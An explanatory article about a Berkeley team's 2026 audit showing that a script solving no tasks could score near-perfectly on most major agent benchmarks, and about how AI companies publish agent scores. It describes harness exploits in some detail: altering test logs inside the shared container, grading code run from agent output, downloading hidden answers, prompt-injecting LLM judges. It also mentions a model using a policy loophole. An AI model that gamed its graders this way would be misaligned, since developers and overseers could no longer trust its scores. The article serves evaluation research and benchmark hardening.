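# What the Berkeley benchmark exploits mean for AI companies' published scores and investor claims

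## Agent benchmark scores and what the Berkeley team showed

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that an AI system carries out by acting in a computer environment, with a program that marks the results. For example, the system may have to repair a piece of software, look something up on a website or change a setting on a desktop computer. The usual published score is the pass rate, the share of tasks that the program marks as solved. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies quote pass rates when they launch models, and engineers use them to choose a model to build on.

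In April 2026, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a program that solved no tasks could get perfect or near-perfect scores on most of eight widely cited agent benchmarks. Hao Wang, a PhD student, led the work with Qiuyang Mang, Alvin Cheung, Koushik Sen and Dawn Song. They tested the benchmarks, not the companies' models, so their result does not by itself show that any published score is wrong. How much it should lower confidence in those scores depends on other facts, including whether real models have cheated in runs that counted, how much correcting a flawed test changes scores, and whether investors rely on the scores.

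### From a bug report to a pass rate

SWE-bench, among the most widely cited of these benchmarks, takes its tasks from ordinary programming work. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the records of GitHub, the website where programmers keep and discuss shared code. A user who finds a fault in a project files an "issue". A programmer then proposes a change in a "pull request", which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. The programmer often includes tests in the same pull request. These short programs run the software and check what it does, so that the fault cannot come back unnoticed.

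This habit is useful to someone building a benchmark because it supplies a problem in a user's own words, a solution known to work and an automatic check. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran the new tests before and after applying the programmer's fix, and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The average project in the set has about 438,000 lines of code, and the average fix changes 33 of them.

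One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for Python software. A user had reported that Sphinx wrongly formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. The researchers tested SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for the purpose. It received the report and the full contents of the files that the real fix had changed, 1,558 lines in all. It had to return a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

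SWE-Llama found the right function but rewrote it to behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the human programmer's fix checks the setting first. The patch failed one of the project's tests, which checks the documentation Sphinx produces when the setting is off, so the task counted as unsolved. SWE-bench gives no partial credit for finding the right place in the code. A patch must apply cleanly and pass every test attached to the task.

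Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, so a patch that fixes one fault by causing another earns nothing. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 tests per task that check existing behaviour. Fewer tests check the bug itself. Only 40% of the tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so the other 60% have a single test for whether the bug is gone.

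The pass rate is the share of tasks solved. The best model in the 2023 paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45 of the 2,294. More than half of its patches were too badly formed for the marking software to apply. Anthropic reports in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, rose from 40% to more than 80% within one year. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists later benchmarks that use the same method for Java and other programming languages, for bug reports that contain images and for adding new features.

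No person reads the patch before it is scored. Jimenez and colleagues warned from the start that passing tests cannot guarantee reliable code, because model-written code is often less thorough, less efficient or harder to read than a programmer's. They were worried about genuine solutions of poor quality. The Berkeley team targeted a different weakness in the same setup. A program decides what counts as a pass, and the system under test may be able to interfere with that program.

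### The harness and the scaffold

Besides the model, a benchmark score depends on the evaluation harness and the scaffold, two pieces of software that people in the field often confuse. The harness sets up the tasks, runs the agent and marks the result. The scaffold is the set of tools, prompts and control loops that a company puts around its model to make it an agent. A language model alone only produces text, so the scaffold turns that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and feeds the results back to the model.

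People confuse the harness with the scaffold partly because Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness". Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, describes in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) a vocabulary that has grown faster than agreement on what the words mean. The makers of a benchmark usually write the harness, while whoever runs a model on the benchmark chooses the scaffold.

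Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a real scaffold, a simple loop in which the model takes one action at a time. The prompt gives the model the issue, the project, the tools it may use and a limit on how much text it may process. It also forbids the model to modify the tests, because the result is graded with the project's original tests. A model that sensibly renamed a function and updated the tests to match would fail even though its fix worked.

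The setup around a model can change its score considerably. In the 2023 experiments, Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program picked which files to show it, and 4.8% of the same tasks, marked the same way, when it saw the files that the real fix had changed. This is one reason Anthropic describes a test of an agent as a test of the model and its scaffold together. The Berkeley team's exploits, however, went through the evaluation harness, and the team's rules excluded tricks in the scaffold.

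### Exploits, reward hacking, contamination and broken tasks

A harness exploit is a way to earn the mark without doing the task, by using a weakness in how the benchmark sets up or marks it. The exploit exists whether or not anyone uses it. Reward hacking is a model's pursuit of a high mark by means other than doing the intended task. If a patch could make the failed Sphinx test report a pass without doing the task, that would be a harness exploit, and a model that submitted such a patch on its own initiative would be reward hacking.

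Agents have more ways to exploit a benchmark than models that only answer questions. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that an agent can often write and run code or use the internet, and that each of these abilities creates unintended ways to complete a task. On SWE-bench, for example, an agent works inside the software that the harness will later test.

Contamination happens earlier, in training. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (2025) describes it as the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in the training data, which lets a model repeat an answer it has already seen. SWE-bench is exposed to this because its bug reports and fixes were public before the benchmark existed. Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of contamination by comparing models' scores on tasks from before 2023 with their scores on later ones. Most models did about equally well on both. GPT-4 solved 1.96%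 of the older tasks and none of the newer ones, but the team had run it on only a quarter of the benchmark, so the difference comes from only a few tasks.

"Contamination" has a second meaning. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses "solution contamination" for cases in which a model finds the answer while it works, for instance by looking up a newer version of the code in which the bug is already fixed. This can happen even if the answer was not in the model's training data. By the definitions above, it is reward hacking, and so is what the post calls "grader gaming", in which the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring.

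A broken task is one whose wording or tests reject correct work or accept incomplete work. It can distort a score even when nobody cheats. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists three faults in the original SWE-bench: tests so specific that they reject correct fixes, issue descriptions too vague to show what the problem is, and computing environments so hard to set up that tests fail regardless of the patch. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A task may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. In Anthropic's view, when a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, it is most often a sign that the task is faulty.

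Other faults raise scores instead of lowering them. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* cites a task in WebArena, a benchmark of jobs on websites, that asks how long a route takes. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and was marked correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. The agent had simply made a mistake and benefited from a careless marking rule. A model that learned to write vague sums to get past the same rule would be reward hacking, so a broken task can become a harness exploit once an agent uses it deliberately.

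Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, asked to book a flight in a benchmark called τ²-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. The benchmark marked this as a failure. One could say that the task was broken and rejected good work, or that it was right not to reward an agent for getting around the rules.

In practice, these problems differ in which models' scores they affect. Contamination and reward hacking raise the score of the model involved, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. A broken task can raise or lower every model's score. A harness exploit affects scores only when it is used.

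### The April audit and the May paper

Buntz (2026) reported the audit on 22 April in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, an article for the trade magazine *R&D World*. The team wrote what he calls an exploit agent, a program that takes a benchmark in place of an AI agent and targets the scoring instead of the tasks. In most cases it made no meaningful use of a language model. It scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, FieldWorkArena and CAR-bench, about 100% on WebArena, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

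The most widely repeated figure came from Buntz's headline, which puts six benchmarks at 100%. His text puts five at 100% and a sixth, WebArena, at roughly 100%. The CAR-bench result covers only that benchmark's hallucination tasks, which test whether an assistant makes things up. These qualifications don't change the finding much, because even the lowest of the eight results, 73%, would be a good score for an agent that did the tasks honestly.

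Wang told Buntz that in older software projects someone designed the whole system before anyone wrote its parts, a stage that the makers of many agent benchmarks skip. The team sees the failure to separate the agent from the system that scores it as a bigger problem than individual bugs in the scoring code. Buntz reported the audit alongside other bad news about the same tests, including OpenAI's decision earlier in the year to stop using SWE-bench Verified.

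In May the five researchers, joined by Hanchen Li, published a fuller study, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It presents BenchJack, a tool that audits benchmarks automatically by running an AI coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code in these experiments, through three stages. First the agent reads the benchmark's code to find out how scoring works and where the tested system's output enters it. Next it looks for known types of flaw. Then it writes and runs an exploit, examines the tasks on which the exploit failed, and revises the exploit until the score stops rising.

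The team ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks, five of which had been in the April audit. They measured a hack rate for each one, which is the share of tasks on which a harness exploit earns credit.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | April audit | BenchJack, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in Python projects | 100% | 500 of 500 tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix larger problems, in several languages | 100% | 731 of 731 |
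| Terminal-Bench | Carry out jobs at the command line | 100% | 241 of 241 |
| WebArena | Complete jobs on websites | About 100% | 812 of 812 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 73% | 369 of 369 |
| GAIA | Answer questions as a general assistant | About 98% | Not covered |
| FieldWorkArena | Help with work in the field | 100% | Not covered |
| CAR-bench | Assist users under set policies | 100% (hallucination tasks) | Not covered |
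| FrontierSWE | Work through very long programming tasks | Not covered | 17 of 17 |
| MLE-bench | Enter machine-learning competitions | Not covered | 74 of 75 |
| SkillsBench | Apply coding skills | Not covered | 79 of 88 |
| NetArena | Manage computer networks | Not covered | 5,000 of 5,030 |
| AgentBench | Do several kinds of task | Not covered | 300 of 903 |

Wang and colleagues describe nine of the ten hack rates as near-perfect. The lowest of the nine is for SkillsBench, where the exploit worked on 79 of 88 tasks, or just under 90%. The nine failures there came from the set-up of the test environments, not from better marking. AgentBench is the exception. The exploit worked on all 300 of its database tasks but on none of the tasks of the other four types. For Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues give 89 tasks in their overview and 241 in their detailed account, but on either count the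 exploit worked on all of them.

OSWorld's hack rate rose from 73% in April to 100% in May because the later exploit was better. A hack rate is therefore only the minimum that a cheat could score, so AgentBench's 33% is weak evidence that its remaining tasks are sound.

### What was wrong with the tests

BenchJack listed 219 distinct flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. They drew up the classes by reviewing cases of reward hacking that others had reported and asking, as a security engineer would, what had made each one possible.

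Two classes of flaw, separately or together, provided the main way to exploit six of the ten benchmarks. In the first, an isolation failure, the agent and the marking program share an environment, so changes the agent makes while it works can affect the marking. In the second, the marking program accepts results from output the agent can alter, such as a log or a score file, without recomputing them. SWE-bench Verified is the clearest example. Its harness runs the project's tests in the same container (a sealed-off software environment) as the agent's patch, then reads the log. On a task like the Sphinx one, a patch could leave the bug unfixed and still make the log record a pass.

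A related flaw arises when the marking program runs the agent's answer as code. This gives the agent some control over the marking program, and a single answer can be enough to change the marks on every answer after it. The main exploits on AgentBench and NetArena worked this way.

Some benchmarks put the answers where the agent can find them, in files on the same machine or on public web pages. NetArena's makers had published 5,000 questions with their answers. Even completely separating the agent from the marking program would not protect those answers, because an agent that can reach the page can look them up.

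The next group of flaws is in the marking rule, and these resemble the broken tasks described above. With weak text matching, the program looks for the right answer anywhere in the reply, so a reply that lists many possible answers will often contain it. With a logic gap, the program checks something easier than the task. FieldWorkArena checked only that the assistant had sent the last message, regardless of its content. OSWorld includes some tasks that are impossible by design, and the correct response is to report that they cannot be done. An agent that declared every task impossible would have received full marks on 30 tasks.

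When a language model grades the answers, an answer can contain text that the model treats as an instruction. Wang and colleagues call this prompt injection and rate most instances as less severe. The last class of flaw is excessive permissions, such as internet access or administrator rights that the tasks do not need. These seldom break a benchmark alone, but they make most of the other flaws easier to exploit.

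The total of 219 flaws is less reliable than the hack rates. Anyone can rerun an exploit to check whether it earns the marks, but an AI agent compiled the list of flaws by reading code, and the authors note that findings are hard to verify while scores are easy. The total also does not show how exposed a given benchmark is. Most of the flaws affect either one task or every task, so a benchmark with dozens of small flaws may be in better shape than one with a single flaw that affects the whole harness. The classes of flaw overlap too. In different parts of the paper, the authors classify the weakness of SWE-bench Verified as isolation failure, trust in alterable output and gaps in logic. Repairs fixed some of the flaws, while others would need a new design.

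### What a hack rate measures

Wang and colleagues required their exploits to work under the conditions of an honest run. Anyone who runs a benchmark on their own computer can get a perfect score by editing the marking program, but that would reveal nothing about the benchmark. Each exploit therefore had to start the benchmark through its official entry point, the command that the benchmark's makers tell users to run, without altering the benchmark's files beforehand. It also had to work through the default scaffold or a minimal one, and it could use only information that a model would see during the evaluation and actions that a model could take.

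A script took the place of the model. Where a benchmark came with a working scaffold, the team instructed BenchJack to keep it and connect it to a mock model that gave prepared replies. Everything else in the run was what a company would use. These rules support the fairly strong claim that a model taking the same actions in a normal run would have received the same scores.

The claim is less secure for two benchmarks, WebArena and MLE-bench. Some WebArena tasks use a language model as the judge, and on those the mock model answered the judge's calls as well as the agent's. A model under test could not answer the judge's calls. It could try to persuade the judge, and the team shows how the benchmark leaves room for that, but it would reach 812 out of 812 only if it succeeded every time. On MLE-bench, the exploit downloaded the original competition data and recovered the hidden answers from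 it. A model with internet access could do the same, but the version of BenchJack that the team packaged for other people forbids exploits from downloading files in order to cheat, so the MLE-bench result would not count under that rule. The figures for the two SWE-bench tests do not depend on answering for a judge or downloading answers.

Even where the rules held, a hack rate describes what is possible. BenchJack could read the benchmark's source code, including the scoring code. It was told to get the highest score without doing the tasks, and it could try again after seeing which attempts had failed. A model in an ordinary SWE-bench run is given a bug report and asked to fix the bug. It might not notice a weakness in the harness, or might not use one it did notice. Wang and colleagues think the danger is real because, in their view, AI agents tend to take the easiest path to a high score.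 But evidence for that has to come from records of actual runs, which the hack rates did not include.

The Berkeley team's exploit works on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the published scores on that benchmark could all be honest, or some could be inflated. The team's central complaint is that a reader who sees only the score has no principled way to tell which. A model that used the exploit on every task would score 100%, so a published score of 80% rules out that kind of wholesale use. Occasional use is harder to exclude. A model that cheated on 15 tasks it would otherwise have failed would gain three percentage points, and a reader could not detect this from the total.

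### What the coverage said about investors

According to the opening of Buntz's article, engineers choose models by their leaderboard scores, companies quote the scores in press releases, and "investors use them to justify valuations". He gives no source for the claim about investors and names no investor, funding round or document in which a score played a part. Wang and colleagues make a similar claim in the first sentence of their abstract, which lists investment among the decisions that agent benchmarks guide, but they give no example either.

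The remark is plausible, and how serious the Berkeley result is for anyone outside engineering depends heavily on it. Its claim about companies is easier to check than its claim about investors. Companies publish their launch announcements, so anyone can see which scores appear there and how much the companies disclose about how they got them, but investors seldom publish their reasons for accepting a valuation.

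## How AI companies publish agent scores

When an AI company launches a model, it usually publishes a launch page for customers and a system card, a long technical report on how it tested the model. The launch page normally has a table comparing models' scores on several benchmarks. The conditions of each run are in footnotes, the system card or a separate methods document. The table alone does not show which scaffold a model used, how long it could reason or how many attempts it had.

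### What the newest launches disclose

OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows of scores and 17 footnotes. The model's scores on agent benchmarks include 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 74.1% on DeepSWE (software engineering), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 41.4% on AutomationBench (business workflows) and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (multi-step professional work). OpenAI tested its own models in its research environment or through the API it sells to developers, and warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. Each score is the highest at any effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. OpenAI gives the number of attempts for only one benchmark and describes scaffolds only in scattered notes.

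The table includes some results that are unfavorable to OpenAI. On the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7.

Anthropic publishes more about capability tests in its system cards than OpenAI does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which launched on 1 September, has about 40 pages of capability results, while OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) concentrates on safety assessments. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 tests in-house and generally took rivals' figures from their developers or from public leaderboards. For the previous model, Fable 5, Anthropic by default ran tests at maximum effort and averaged the results over five trials, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card. That rule is more informative than OpenAI's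 because it fixes the effort in advance and gives the number of runs.

The table for Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counts 15 rows of scores, with one of the two new Claude models ahead in 13. The agent benchmarks include FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, and FrontierSWE v2, a later version of a test BenchJack exploited in May. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, points out that seven rows have no score for either GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A lead in such a row is no evidence of how Claude compares with the missing rival. Anthropic notes that it ran each model only once for one chart, in which agents spend 30 hours on a mathematical proof.

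Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon and then Gemini 4 Carbon in the autumn. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an automated site's check of the Argon launch, counts 19 rows in Google's table and finds that Google measured Argon's score itself in ten of them. The conditions are clearer in outside tests. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon scores 59 on a coding index at high effort using Google's scaffold, Antigravity CLI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 62 at maximum effort using Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. The three-point gap is therefore between systems that differ in scaffold and effort setting as well as model.

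### Which of the eight audited benchmarks remain

Three of the eight benchmarks in the April audit still appeared in the September launches. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has a section on SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all quoted scores on new versions of Terminal-Bench and OSWorld (Terminal-Bench 4.0 and OSWorld 2.0). The other five, SWE-bench Verified, WebArena, GAIA, FieldWorkArena and CAR-bench, have no row in the GPT-6 Astra table and no section in Anthropic's card.

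In December 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 with scores of 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In June 2026, two months after the audit, SWE-bench Pro was still a headline test for Fable 5, which scored 80.3% according to The Decoder. By September, OpenAI's results table had no SWE-bench row.

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February, before the Berkeley audit. In July it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because its own review had found many broken tasks. The timing does not show that the Berkeley exploits caused these changes. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) sees a general pattern in which companies adopt a test, scores approach the maximum and a newer test replaces it.

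The newest tables therefore mostly list benchmarks that the April audit did not cover. The Berkeley team's exploits might fail on Terminal-Bench 4.0 or OSWorld 2.0, but a new version number does not prove that the benchmark's makers have separated the agent from the grading program. OpenAI's notes on GPT-6 Astra cover effort, time limits and grading, but not whether an agent could interfere with the grading.

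### How one model gets several scores

Before running a benchmark, a company has to choose which version of its model to test. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to approved organisations. When a task triggered a safety filter, Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June, handed the work to an older, weaker model, and this lowered its score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World (2026) lists Mythos 5 at 88.0% and Fable 5 at 84.3%, although the two are identical apart from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, claudefa.st, a site about Anthropic's products, lists Mythos 5.1 at 60.9% and Fable 5.1 at 55.8%.

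According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some tasks or passed them to the older model. Vonk found that the cybersecurity and biology figures in the Fable column of Anthropic's November table belong to Mythos. These figures measure what the underlying model can do, but most customers cannot buy it in that form.

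Scores also depend on the scaffold. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites the researchers behind SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming tasks, who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. The scaffold includes any instructions given to the model, even a few sentences. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a message telling it to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code", which is close to what the benchmark rewards. OpenAI says that it did not optimise the message for the test and that customers get similar instructions in Codex, its coding product. The score may well be realistic for a Codex user, but it is less useful for comparing GPT-6 Astra with a model that did not receive the message.

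The effort setting can change scores even more. Digital Applied reports that on the hardest part of an earlier version of FrontierCode, Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every setting. A company could truthfully report a lead of about 6 points or about 25, depending on the setting.

Raising a model's effort setting does not always raise its score. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 45.3% at the High setting, at an average cost of $6.72 per task, and 49.1% at Xhigh, the next setting up. At Max, the top setting, it scored lower than at Xhigh and cost an average of $44.70 per task. Anthropic compared the 49.1% with 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but Carbon had run at Medium. Fable gained 3.8 points between High and Xhigh, so the difference in effort settings could explain part of its eight-point lead over Carbon.

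OpenAI's rule of quoting a model's highest score at any effort setting also biases its published scores upward, because every score contains some luck. For Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at the command line, Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Suppose a model is equally good at five effort settings and each score has an independent standard error of 4 points. The highest of the five scores would then be, on average, almost 5 points above the model's true level. Real settings differ in quality, and their errors are partly shared because the tasks are the same, so the true bias is probably smaller.

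Limits on a run can cut a score sharply. On a test OpenAI built from 20 recent software vulnerabilities, its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% when limited to 300 turns. The same model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI put the lower score in the table, next to 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and the higher one in a footnote.

Agent scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets at each task. OpenAI discloses this for one benchmark, SRE-Bench, which requires a model to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one and 68.7% within four. If every task were equally hard for Sol and each attempt independent, four attempts would have brought it to about 96%. It gained much less because it kept failing the same tasks. The effect of retries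 therefore depends on the model and the test, so no formula can convert a four-attempt score into a one-attempt score.

Finally, different tests can share a name. In September, OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's scores on FrontierCode 1.1, which were 64.5% on the Extended set and 53.3% on the Main set. In November, Anthropic published a score of 42.8% for the same model on FrontierCode 2.0. A reader who missed the version numbers might think the model had got worse.

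### The launches of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each launched a model in the first days of September, and all four published a score on DeepSWE. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie observes that a reader might conclude from these figures that Meta now had the best model for programming and that Anthropic was far behind.

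Marie, who writes a newsletter on language models, compared the tables and the methods documents behind them and found that the four scores came from more than one experiment. Each company had measured its own model and taken the other models' scores from other sources. Google says its rivals' figures are self-reported unless it notes otherwise. Google and Meta both took competitors' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard of DataCurve, a data company.

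Some numbers in OpenAI's table also seem to come from Anthropic. Marie noticed that the Terminal-Bench 4.0 row exactly repeated four figures from Anthropic's announcement (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3). OpenAI has apparently revised the row since then, changing Fable 5's score from 42.0 to 44.5 and Opus 5's from 52.3 to 52.6. GPT-6 Astra's score may also have changed, since Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reported 57.7% at launch and the page now lists 57.9%. These changes are small, but they mean that anyone quoting a launch page needs to give the date.

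Borrowing a published score is not improper, and Marie thinks it can be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar scaffold. But he objects to the unequal treatment. The new model may get the newest scaffold, the highest effort and a careful search for good settings, while its competitors get older scores from less favourable runs.

Readers can see how much the conditions vary by tracking one older model across several tables. The companies used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison because both were already on the market.

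| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

Meta's table gives Opus 5 a business-workflow score almost twice as high as another published score, but the model itself had not improved. Marie attributes gaps of this size to differences in benchmark version, scaffold, tools, budget or scoring, and readers cannot tell which from the published figures alone.

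Opus 5 scored 5.2 points lower on OSWorld 2.0 in OpenAI's table than in Anthropic's results, and a footnote partly explains the gap. OpenAI used results that the benchmark's makers had obtained with the official settings, on a subset of tasks that works without internet access. Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading.

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the best model in the world for operating a computer, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and left the cell for Fable 5.1 empty in its table. CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1* lists Anthropic's figure for that model as 77.9%. Each company's customers could believe that they had the better model. If Fable 5.1 lost the same 5.2 points under the conditions of OpenAI's table, it would score 72.7%, roughly tied with GPT-6 Astra. This estimate is rough, since Fable 5.1 might lose more or less, but it shows that the two companies'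 tables cannot establish which model performs better.

The same problem recurred in November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed its new model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI added that the leaderboard result for Fable 5.2 excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model. On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a broader set of tests. Both rankings can be right because they are based on different tests.

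### Notes on memorisation

Some footnotes concern the test itself rather than how the company ran it. In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with an asterisk beside its score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro. Ganhotra quotes the note: "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Such memorisation is a sign of contamination. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it acknowledged in a footnote that its "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of the test.

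Ganhotra wants every leaderboard score to come with an audit trail, and complains that the companies know enough to add a warning but still publish the number. Arguably, a score with a warning is better than a score without one, and dropping an established test would make it harder to compare new models with old ones. The warning alone shows only that a score may be too high, so readers need a second score that leaves out the suspect tasks to judge by how much.

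### Tests that only the company can run

A company can avoid contamination by writing new tasks and keeping them secret. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE (Internal), against 68.5% for its previous model, GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and disclosed nothing about the test's contents or how anyone had checked it. Anthropic likewise reported results from an internal programming test for Opus 4.7 and compared the model only with its predecessor.

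The 4.6-point gain on Expert-SWE is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, each score would have a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the difference could easily be luck. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the gain would probably be real. Outsiders also cannot check whether the tasks are broken or the harness is open to exploits. BenchJack, the Berkeley team's auditing tool, reads a benchmark's code, so nobody outside OpenAI could use it on a secret test.

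OpenAI disclosed somewhat more in September. Its table for GPT-6 Astra lists results from internal tests of design, data science and database migration, and this time it includes scores for some rival models. On database migration, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9%, Fable 5.1 57.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.7%. This comparison is more informative than the one for Expert-SWE, but OpenAI still chose the tasks, ran the models and graded the results.

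A company can open its own benchmark to outside testers. In December 2025, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2 using its own benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, did so 59.6% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, from Google, 53.3%. Artificial Analysis now runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which both Anthropic and Google have quoted in their launches. An outside tester can at least run every model under the same conditions, which is impossible if the test is only available inside the company that made it.

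### The Llama 4 submission

Selective reporting was a problem before agent benchmarks became prominent. In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised its high position on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Maverick appeared in second place, but Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation instead of the downloadable one. It disclosed this in the small print of its announcement. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. When they later ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

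*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they liked best. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it launched Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but publishing only the highest of many scores still tends to overstate a model's ability. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true level. This selection resembles OpenAI's practice of quoting the best result at any effort, but OpenAI states its rule under the table, while visitors to Chatbot Arena could not see how many versions Meta had tried. It is not a harness exploit, because Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer.

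## What people conclude from the Berkeley result

Commentators on the Berkeley audit rarely deny that its exploits work, but they disagree about what the exploits mean for the scores that AI companies publish. The Berkeley team thinks nobody should trust a score until someone has attacked the benchmark's evaluation harness and repaired it. Critics answer that a weakness in a test is not evidence that a company or its model exploited it. OpenAI's audits of two SWE-bench tests found contamination and broken tasks, which can distort scores even when no agent cheats. One could also argue that none of this matters much to investors, who can look at revenue instead.

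### The case for securing the harness first

Wang and colleagues argue that a pass rate is poor evidence that a model can do the tasks if an agent could get the same score without doing any of them. They also warn that researchers may waste effort on methods that raise scores by gaming the test, and that a model that learns to game tests in training may do the same in real work. Both harms could occur even if every score in a launch table were honest.

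Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks must be "secure by design", meaning that the harness should leave an agent no easy way to cheat. They don't think it is sufficient to check each run afterwards, usually by having a language model read the record of what the agent did. This adds to the cost of every run and can find an exploit only after an agent has used it. They also cite research showing that such detectors are "gullible and unreliable".

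That standard is hard to meet. When the team had an AI agent repair the benchmarks, almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones. One round of repairs cut the hack rate by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to exploit, which the team attributes to basic design choices that a patch cannot undo. Anyone who applied the Berkeley standard strictly would have to set aside every score on the audited versions of those two tests.

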